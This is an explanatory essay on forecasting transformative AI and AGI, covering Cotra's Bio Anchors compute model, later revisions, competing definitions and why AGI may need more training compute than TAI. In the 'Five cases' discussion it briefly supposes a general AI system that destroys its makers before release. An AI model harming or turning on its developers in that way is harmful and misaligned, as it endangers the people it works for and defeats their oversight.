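# Transformative AI and AGI as forecasting targets: how much later AGI may come, and how to adjust a compute-based forecast

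## How forecasts are made from computing power

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually aim at one of two targets. *Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that can change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which forecasters usually define as speeding up world economic growth about tenfold. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Because TAI is defined by its economic effect and AGI by its range of abilities, they may arrive at different times. A forecaster who has a date for TAI must therefore decide whether AGI will come in the same year, earlier or later.

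How to adjust a TAI forecast for AGI depends on how the forecaster arrived at the TAI date. Many of the most detailed forecasts are based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation building the system would take and how quickly that amount is becoming affordable, then finds the year in which someone could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind, Bio Anchors, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020). Several later models borrow its structure.

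### Training, FLOP and effective compute

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network rather than by writing out its behaviour as instructions. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses the example of speech recognition. The network receives a recording and outputs a guess at the words. A training program then compares the guess with the correct transcript and adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better guess more likely. After millions of repetitions, the network transcribes speech reliably. Each repetition requires arithmetic, so the total computation grows with the size of the network and the number of examples.

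Forecasters measure the total computation used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOP per second is a different unit, used for the speed of a machine or a brain.) GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Because the totals vary so much, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is an increase of three OOMs.

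The *training requirement* for a target is the computation needed to train a system that meets it. The requirement must be stated for a particular year, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, reaching a given level of capability in 2024 took about a tenth of the physical computation it took in 2022. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 therefore counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2022 terms. A forecaster will get the same arrival year by holding the requirement fixed and letting effective compute grow as by letting the requirement fall and counting physical FLOP.

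### Six guesses at the training requirement

Cotra made the question concrete by asking about a single trained model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it worked across the economy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, she described this model as general-purpose enough to do that but "not necessarily full blown AGI". Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked to the human brain, the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into "training" it.

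The answer depends on what counts as the training period, which could be a childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra set out six hypotheses, called the biological anchors, and gave each a probability. The medians and weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
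| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of work | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
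| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Cotra told Filan that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which reflects her uncertainty.

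The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and best illustrate how the estimate works. It starts from the brain's processing power, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. His argument is roughly that each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra then adjusted this figure for two reasons. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human, which might reduce the computing power needed by one order of magnitude. But engineers' designs tend to be worse than nature's, as with cameras and eyes, and she thought machine learning was a couple of orders of magnitude behind nature. Together, these adjustments gave a model ten times the size of the brain, performing 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person takes in during one second.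 Typical network designs of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

The training bill is then a product of three terms:

$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. The model needs *KP^α* training examples, where *K* and *α* are constants that Cotra estimated from machine learning theory and existing training runs. *H* is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds the model must work before one example yields feedback.

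Horizon length is the least familiar quantity in the model, and the one Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once. A program that learns the video game StarCraft by winning and losing gets it after a ten-minute match. A student who works on a hard maths problem for an hour and then checks the back of the book has a horizon of an hour. For natural selection, one example is an animal's life. Since *H* multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive. (METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of task a finished model can complete. That is a different thing.)

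Cotra's small example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, with *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. With her central values for a transformative model, the same formula gives about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon. A one-second horizon is therefore near the bottom of her range for these anchors, 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

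Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently models learn in training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 years' worth of play, while human professionals need a few years. She thought that a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do to transform the economy on its own, and that developers would have to train for this ability directly. Each training example would then be a whole episode of learning something new. Evolution, which produced this ability in humans, got feedback once a generation.

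However, much valuable work can be split into short tasks. Cotra's examples include customer service calls and routine programming. Human supervisors can also reward a promising intermediate step without waiting for the final outcome, and a model may combine short steps of reasoning into a long plan. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Karnofsky reports that some technical reviewers thought even the most important tasks would fall at the low end of the range for training compute.

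### From a requirement to a year

Three trends then determine what a developer can afford. Epoch AI gives Cotra's assumptions:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

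Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available in each year. The share of the requirement distribution below that amount is the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by then.

A rough version of the calculation starts with the gap between the median requirement, about 10³⁵ FLOP according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, and the roughly 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3. That gap is twelve orders of magnitude. The three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, so closing the gap would take thirty years from 2020, until 2050. The full model has caps, a faster rise in spending before 2025 and a distribution in place of a single number, but its results are similar, with a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and put the probability of TAI by 2036 at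 about 15%. She chose 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance within twenty years was at least 10%.

Strictly, these are probabilities that a developer could afford the computation, and one that could might still lack suitable data or training environments. However, a collection of cheaper specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term and understate them in the long term. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method more modestly, as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive.

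### What happened to the dates

Two years later, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Part of the update corrected an error in her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low.

By 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what happened. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big error was in algorithmic progress, where she assumed gains of about 30% a year and the measured figure was about 200%, a tripling. Overall, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that the retrospective says she expected. *Takeoff speeds update*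 makes a similar comparison for a later model by Tom Davidson and finds growth by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with an expected 2.5.

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative model because researchers can't yet aim for one directly, as they can with a narrow benchmark. That adjustment explains only the smaller part of the error, since even a 16-month halving time is a gain of about 70% a year, far short of a tripling. The retrospective attributes the rest to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet had become easy and left little room for improvement. The tripling is itself uncertain.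 *Takeoff speeds update* notes that it rests on limited data and that nobody has cleanly separated the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

The retrospective is less convincing on horizon length, which concerns how often a model gets feedback during training, not how long a task takes people. Under the shortest anchor, a brain-sized network with frequent feedback would be enough for AGI at around 10³² FLOP. The retrospective treats this as refuted because current systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and AGI has not arrived. But *Takeoff speeds update* puts the leading models of late 2024 at around 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so their shortcomings can't refute a claim about models trained with several orders of magnitude more compute.

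The retrospective says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses the measured growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update*, which works through such a revision in detail, attributes less of the change in dates to faster growth. Faster growth alone moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That cut rests on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is much weaker evidence than a trend in spending.

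Neither 2050 nor 2040 is therefore a current compute-based estimate, but forecasters still use the structure of Cotra's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE adopted her method for setting the training requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures team now sets the required effective compute from METR's time horizons instead of biology. The team's target is an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

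### Where the target enters

The same compute-based method can forecast an automated coder, a transformative model or an AGI, and only the training requirement depends directly on which of these is the target. A dollar buys the same number of FLOP for all three. Forecasters can also keep the same assumptions about spending and the general efficiency of algorithms, at least as a first approximation.

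The forecast's dependence on its target is easy to overlook in Bio Anchors because every anchor refers to a human or to human ancestry. The Epoch AI summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition of TAI. Other writers switch from TAI to human-level AI or AGI without comment. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* presents her 10³⁵ FLOP as the requirement for human-level AI, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her forecast an AGI timeline. Cotra did distinguish between the targets. When Filan asked whether the model had to be as smart as humans, she answered "a bit less", and she reduced the model's size by an order of magnitude to reflect that difference.

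Her 2022 revision shows the same thing on a larger scale. In 2020 she imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Meeting that lower bar would take a smaller model and a shorter horizon, so the training requirement fell and the forecast date moved earlier. A forecaster who moves from TAI to AGI can likewise raise the training requirement if AGI is harder, or lower it if AGI is easier, and then find the new date on the same affordability curve. The curve can still shift if TAI arrives first and speeds up the research that leads to AGI.

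## Two targets: economic effect and range of tasks

Neither TAI nor AGI has one agreed definition. Some definitions of AGI are nearly the same as some definitions of TAI, but others have so little in common that a system could meet one and never meet the other. A forecaster has to know which definition of each term applies before converting a date for TAI into a date for AGI.

### Definitions of transformative AI

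In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two because they were the most significant developments he could think of. Open Philanthropy was preparing to make risks from AI a major priority, and he wanted a term for the size of AI's effect on the world, regardless of how the AI worked internally.

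That wording leaves a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky admitted, and he added a more detailed version. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
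- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The conditions differ considerably in how general the AI has to be. Running a surveillance state may not take the very broad abilities needed to do most of the world's jobs. Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive concept than AGI, which he defined, following Wikipedia at the time, as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. One of his examples is a system that analyses scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did and still lack many human abilities. Such systems also mattered to his forecast, because he thought there were many routes to TAI, some of which didn't require copying most of what brains do.

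Karnofsky later built his forecasts around the scientific route. He called his target PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is easier to picture than a revolution, but the definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. Machines already do most of the calculating and illustrating that scientists once did by hand, and the automated share of research could rise from 90% to 99% over many years without growth ever looking unusual. PASTA therefore amounts to TAI only if fully automating research would make progress dramatically faster, as Karnofsky believes it would.

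Cotra replaced the comparison with a number, defining TAI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast interview, she explained that growth had risen about tenfold with the Industrial Revolution, from 0.1% a year to 1%. A tenfold rise today would take it from 2–3% to 20–30%. Her definition covers one system or a collection of them and considers only their impact. She told Filan that people otherwise ask whether an AI that has no feelings, or one that can't love, would count. But the definition gives no concrete picture of the AI, so Bio Anchors uses a single trained model as a stand-in.

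*Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, gives another definition: AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Their survey, run at three AI conferences in 2018, counted tasks rather than jobs, so an AI that can do half of a lawyer's tasks adds to the total even though it can't replace the lawyer. This definition is close to Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages, and neither refers to growth, but AI could meet one and not the other. If AI could do half of all paid tasks, and these were mostly the badly paid ones, it would meet the survey's threshold while covering perhaps a third of wages.

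Some writers also use "transformative" for much smaller changes. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the word applied to everything from the AI products of the day to a new industrial revolution. Some definitions were nearly circular, such as one that referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but left "radical" undefined. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed reserving "transformative AI" for changes like those brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine, and calling anything on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution "radically transformative AI".

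They compare such changes by how many areas of life they affect, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons transformed war between great powers very suddenly but affected far fewer areas of life than electricity did. The Industrial Revolution ranks high on all of these measures.

Cotra and Karnofsky's TAI belongs in the radical category. Open Philanthropy published a note clarifying that its term referred to a far larger change than people usually mean by transformative technologies or a "4th industrial revolution". A forecaster who treats a business report's date for "transformative AI" as a date for tenfold growth has unknowingly switched to forecasting a much larger change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that the smaller kind of change has historically come first, as when people domesticated plants before the agricultural revolution and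 built steam engines before the industrial one.

### Able to cause growth, or has caused it

Cotra defines TAI by what AI systems could do to the economy. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she described systems that would speed up growth tenfold "if we were just selling them in a free market". They would still be TAI if their owners used them to seek a military advantage instead and the growth never appeared in any statistics.

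Other definitions require the effect to have already happened. Matthew Barnett, who has also worked on forecasting TAI, sets thresholds for actual world output and energy use. Some definitions of AGI are similar. METR's *AGI*, a short overview of definitions, includes one that requires AI to generate $100 billion in profits and another, from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, that requires world GDP to grow by 10% a year.

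AI can't cause growth before it is capable of doing so, so TAI in the realised sense can't arrive before TAI in the capability sense. It may arrive years later, or not at all. A compute-based forecast gives a date for the capability sense, because it estimates when a developer could afford to train the system. A forecaster who wants a date for the realised sense must add time for adoption.

The two senses are easy to confuse. Karnofsky's word "precipitates" suggests something that has happened, yet his condition on jobs concerns only what AI could do. His condition on science mixes the two, since the AI must be capable of the research and people must also eventually credit the resulting technology with a revolution. Nobody could confirm the second part until long afterwards. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee define TAI as AI that replaces humans, but their survey asked when it would be *feasible*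 for AI to do a given share of human tasks. The answers are therefore dates for a capability, and the replacement itself could come much later.

The capability version has its own weakness, because it depends on an imagined world. A free market presumably has no laws against using AI, but it's less clear whether the forecaster should also imagine that firms have already reorganised around the technology, or that there are enough chips to meet demand. The more obstacles a forecaster imagines away, the earlier their forecast for TAI, so two people who agree about everything a system can do can still disagree by years about when TAI arrives. The realised version avoids this problem because anyone can look up the growth figures.

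However, growth figures don't show what caused the growth, and none of these definitions explains what it means for AI to "precipitate" or "cause" it. The world economy grew almost threefold during the Industrial Revolution, if one dates it from 1760 to 1840, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The later growth couldn't have been that large without software. One could argue that software has already precipitated a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, or equally that it was only one of many causes.

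Cotra's tenfold threshold answers part of this objection. Thirtyfold growth over 80 years is about 4.3% a year, compared with a little over 1% during the Industrial Revolution, so the rate rose three or four times, not ten. But if growth did rise tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed about where it is now, somebody would still have to judge whether AI had caused the acceleration or only contributed to it. Cotra saw a related problem with forecasts that simply extend the historical growth curve, since the growth they predict might come from a different technology, such as uploaded human minds.

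A growth threshold excludes some futures that most people would call transformed. An economy that grows by 1% a year for 150 years ends up only four or five times its original size, but in that time AI could still have permanently settled who holds power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would count this as transformative, because their definition rests on irreversible change and treats unusual growth only as an indicator. Cotra's definition would exclude it unless the same AI could also have produced enough growth to meet the threshold. The tenfold threshold is still the most useful version for a forecaster who needs a number.

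### Definitions of AGI

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do and leave out its effects. METR traces an early one to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of AI that rivals the human brain and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI. Systems at the lowest level, "Emerging", match unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, and those at the highest, "Superhuman", outperform every skilled human. METR uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months.

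These definitions differ in the share of tasks AI must be able to do. OpenAI's definition requires only "most", which could leave a large part of the economy's work to people. The one in Tom Davidson's growth model requires AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks. If the last few tasks are the hardest to automate, AI could meet OpenAI's definition well before it meets Davidson's.

They also differ on whether one system must do everything. Davidson allows several systems to share the tasks. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, defined AGI as AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is the machine. A set of specialised programs would fail this test unless they were integrated well enough to hold a conversation on any subject the judge chose.

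Cost is another difference, and people often leave it out. In answering a question from Open Philanthropy, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. This is far more demanding than a test of ability, because it includes physical work, which may require capable robots, and excludes even a very capable system if it costs more than the people it would replace.

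Economists' definitions are similarly broad. *What Will Remain for People to Do* defines AGI as machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people. For the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Neither definition requires people to stop working, and both works argue that some paid work may remain. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from accessory work, which is not. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, while some accessory work may stay entirely with humans. AGI in this sense could therefore arrive without human jobs ever disappearing entirely.

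Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the economy aside and compare AI with a person. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results and that shaped most modern intelligence tests. From it they take ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

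- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Assessors give the AI tasks like those psychologists give people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means they couldn't keep learning from experience as a person does. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so its score doesn't measure how far AI is from AGI today.

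The total has to be read with care even for the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every area, and that strength in one shouldn't make up for a serious weakness in another. It therefore compares scores under different ways of averaging:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

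Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in one area, as a fraction of full marks, and *p* determines how much strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which for GPT-5 is 57%. With *p* = 0.5, the same ten scores give 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the result falls to zero because GPT-5 scored zero in one of the areas.

The choice of *p* doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, since a system with full marks in every area scores 100% under any average. But it matters a lot for extrapolation. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% in early 2029. Forecasting AGI from that line means assuming that long-term memory, where both models scored zero, will reach full marks by then.

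An AI with a perfect score might still be unable to do many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and caution that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They don't test specialised professional knowledge or physical skills, so a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI can perform surgery or audit a bank, which most well-educated adults can't do either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues also don't state whether it's enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. An employer might need one that also notices what has to be done and does it unprompted.

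### Five cases

The table compares five hypothetical kinds of AI with three definitions of TAI and three of AGI. "All cognitive tasks" means that one or more systems can do every cognitive task at the level of a human professional, regardless of cost.

| Case | TAI: Karnofsky's detailed version | TAI: could cause tenfold growth | TAI: has caused tenfold growth | AGI: all cognitive tasks | AGI: nearly all work at human cost or less | AGI: abilities of an educated adult |
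| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many narrow systems that together automate research | Yes, if their research leads to a revolution | Probably | Not at first | No | No | No |
| A general system that costs too much to run widely | Only through research | Probably not | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cheap general system that the law bars from most jobs | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
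| AI that does all desk work, without robots | Perhaps | Disputed | Not at first | Yes | No | Probably |
| A narrow AI weapon that causes a catastrophe and no growth | Yes, if the catastrophe is large enough | No | No | No | No | No |

The narrow research systems are the standard example of TAI without AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include a similar idea, Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", among their examples of radically transformative AI. Cotra's lower bar of 2022, AI that automates most of the work of AI research, also belongs here. But besides running experiments, researchers write grant applications, train students, argue with referees and decide which problems are worth years of work. A collection of systems that did all of this would have a very wide range of abilities, and it could count as AGI under Davidson's definition, which allows for collections. The example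 therefore works best if research needs only a limited set of skills, or if people continue to do the parts that AI can't.

Suppose a general system can do any desk job, but an hour of its work costs $10,000. It would pass every test of ability, but almost nobody would employ it, so it would have little effect on growth. It fails Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's version of AGI and may fail Davidson's, depending on whether a system this expensive can "readily" perform a task. This situation might not last long, because firms would still pay for the system to work on extremely valuable problems, including how to make computing cheaper.

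The system that the law keeps out of most jobs counts as TAI under the capability version but not the realised one. Karnofsky's condition concerns the jobs that AI could do, and Cotra's assumes a free market, without the ban. Someone who takes "wherever profitable" to mean profitable under existing law would not count the system, since illegal uses are rarely profitable. The law doesn't change what the system can do, so it can't delay AGI once the system exists, though it can delay the economic growth indefinitely.

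AI that does desk work without robots is probably the most realistic of the five. Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* takes the possibility seriously because progress in general-purpose robots has lagged behind progress in cognitive tasks. It defines remote work as anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. AI that did all such work at an expert level would be AGI by METR's definition, even though the work of builders and nurses would change little. It would meet Karnofsky's condition on wages only if desk work earned more than half of the world's pay. Whether it could cause tenfold growth depends on how much the remaining physical work would limit total output, which economists disagree about.

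The same catastrophe can count as TAI under one definition and not under another. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, and he named autonomous weapons as a possible cause. A definition that depends on economic growth excludes a narrow weapon, however many people it kills. A more capable AI could be harder to classify. If a general system destroyed its makers before anyone had sold it, it would have been AGI. It might well have been TAI by Cotra's definition too, because selling it could have produced the required growth, but TAI would never have arrived by Barnett's thresholds.

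### When one target implies the other

Under some pairs of definitions, every AGI must also be TAI. A forecaster's probabilities then have to satisfy

$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) \le P(\text{TAI by year } t)$$

for every year, and AGI can't come first. Under other pairs the implication runs in the opposite direction, or there isn't one.

| AGI means AI that ... | TAI means AI that ... | Relation |
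| --- | --- | --- |
| can do nearly all human work at human cost or less | can do at least half of paid tasks | AGI implies TAI |
| can do nearly all human work at human cost or less | could cause tenfold growth | AGI implies TAI only with further assumptions |
| can do all cognitive tasks, at any cost | could cause tenfold growth | Neither implies the other |
| has the abilities of an educated adult | meets either condition above | Neither implies the other |
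| outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | can do at least half of paid tasks | Nearly the same target |
| has raised world growth to 10% a year | has raised world growth tenfold | TAI implies AGI |

The inference that AGI would also be transformative AI is safest when both are defined by how much work AI can do, since AI that can do nearly all work can also do half of it. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2016, writing that any AGI would "likely" meet his condition on jobs and wages. He was right to say only "likely". His condition limits cost and the Wikipedia definition of AGI doesn't, so a general system that is too expensive would be AGI without meeting his condition.

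Predicting economic growth from the work AI can do requires a theory of how the economy behaves. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all economically valuable work, output eventually grows in line with the supply of computing power. If the world then expanded that supply by 5% a year, output would eventually grow at about 5%, far short of the tenfold threshold. If the supply doubled every two years, growth would easily pass the threshold. Many forecasters think rapid expansion is likely because AI workers could build more chips and power stations, but no definition of AGI includes this economic claim.

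TAI rarely implies AGI by definition, as the narrow research systems show. The exception, in the last row, is Nadella's definition of AGI, which requires only 10% growth. AI that raised world growth to 20–30% a year would meet that threshold first. TAI could also require something close to AGI for an economic reason. If the tasks people still had to do always held back total output, growth might not rise tenfold until AI had taken over nearly every task.

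The two targets that matter most for a compute-based forecast are AI that could cause tenfold growth and AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. Neither implies the other, so the definitions don't determine which arrives first. The order depends on how much more computation, if any, it takes to train a system that can do all of those tasks than one that can do enough of them to transform the economy.

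## Why AGI may be harder to build

The case for expecting AGI later than TAI rests on three premises:

1. AI can have very large economic effects while it does only part of human work.
2. The tasks left over at that point are harder for AI. They include long projects, skills that have to be learned from a few examples, and work that must be right nearly every time.
3. With current methods, making AI capable of harder tasks takes more effective compute.

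If all three are true, AGI has a higher training requirement than TAI. The difference, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, is the *compute gap*. If AI has to be almost fully general before it can transform the economy, the gap is close to zero. If the remaining tasks are harder in a way that more computation can't fix, AGI may still come later, but a compute-based model can't estimate how much later.

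### Large effects from partial automation

Cotra relied on this premise in 2022, when she lowered her bar for transformative AI from a model that could do almost all remote work to one that could automate most AI research. She originally thought that AI scientists would greatly enlarge the research workforce, and that the faster technological progress would lead to further acceleration. She came to think this process could start earlier, with AI that made AI progress many times faster.

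In her example, human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, but only one year if they suddenly had AI developers that made the field progress ten times as fast. So the world would change almost as quickly after AI research was automated as after science was.

The model could be smaller because automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. Cotra also shortened the horizon. Her median in 2020 was several subjective hours, mainly because she expected that developers would have to train the model to learn new skills efficiently. By 2022 she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need this training, though she had seen little evidence that it was taking less compute.

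AI research is an unusually good field for a model that learns inefficiently, because developers can train it on a huge amount of existing code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its results. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. That implies a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her original short-horizon anchor, so this change alone cuts the compute needed for training by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

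Cotra still expected AI to eventually learn new skills efficiently. She now thought this would probably happen after coding models that learn less efficiently had greatly accelerated AI research. If she is right, TAI will arrive before AI has this ability, which AGI needs.

One objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so a company could automate all its programmers and still have to wait for chips. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers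 remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants.

This supports the idea that AI can have large effects before it is general, but the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But her 2022 bar was AI that made progress many times faster, and a doubling doesn't reach it.

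Partial automation could also have large effects outside research. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, workers receive about half of it, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. A one-off gain of 10% would be enormous, but it would not be a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Whether partial automation could cause such a rise depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output.

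### The tasks left over

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR's time horizons. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its curve crosses 50% and 80%.

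According to Naam, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Claims that AI can't complete hour-long tasks are therefore out of date, at least for software tasks with a clear test of success.

High reliability is a much more demanding requirement. METR's curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

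where *t* is the time a human takes, *t*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls. METR's early estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. That makes *β* about 0.53. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about nine seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, because a few faulty tasks could distort the curve at that end. But it does show why a long 50% horizon says little about work like processing payments, where one failure in a hundred may be too many.

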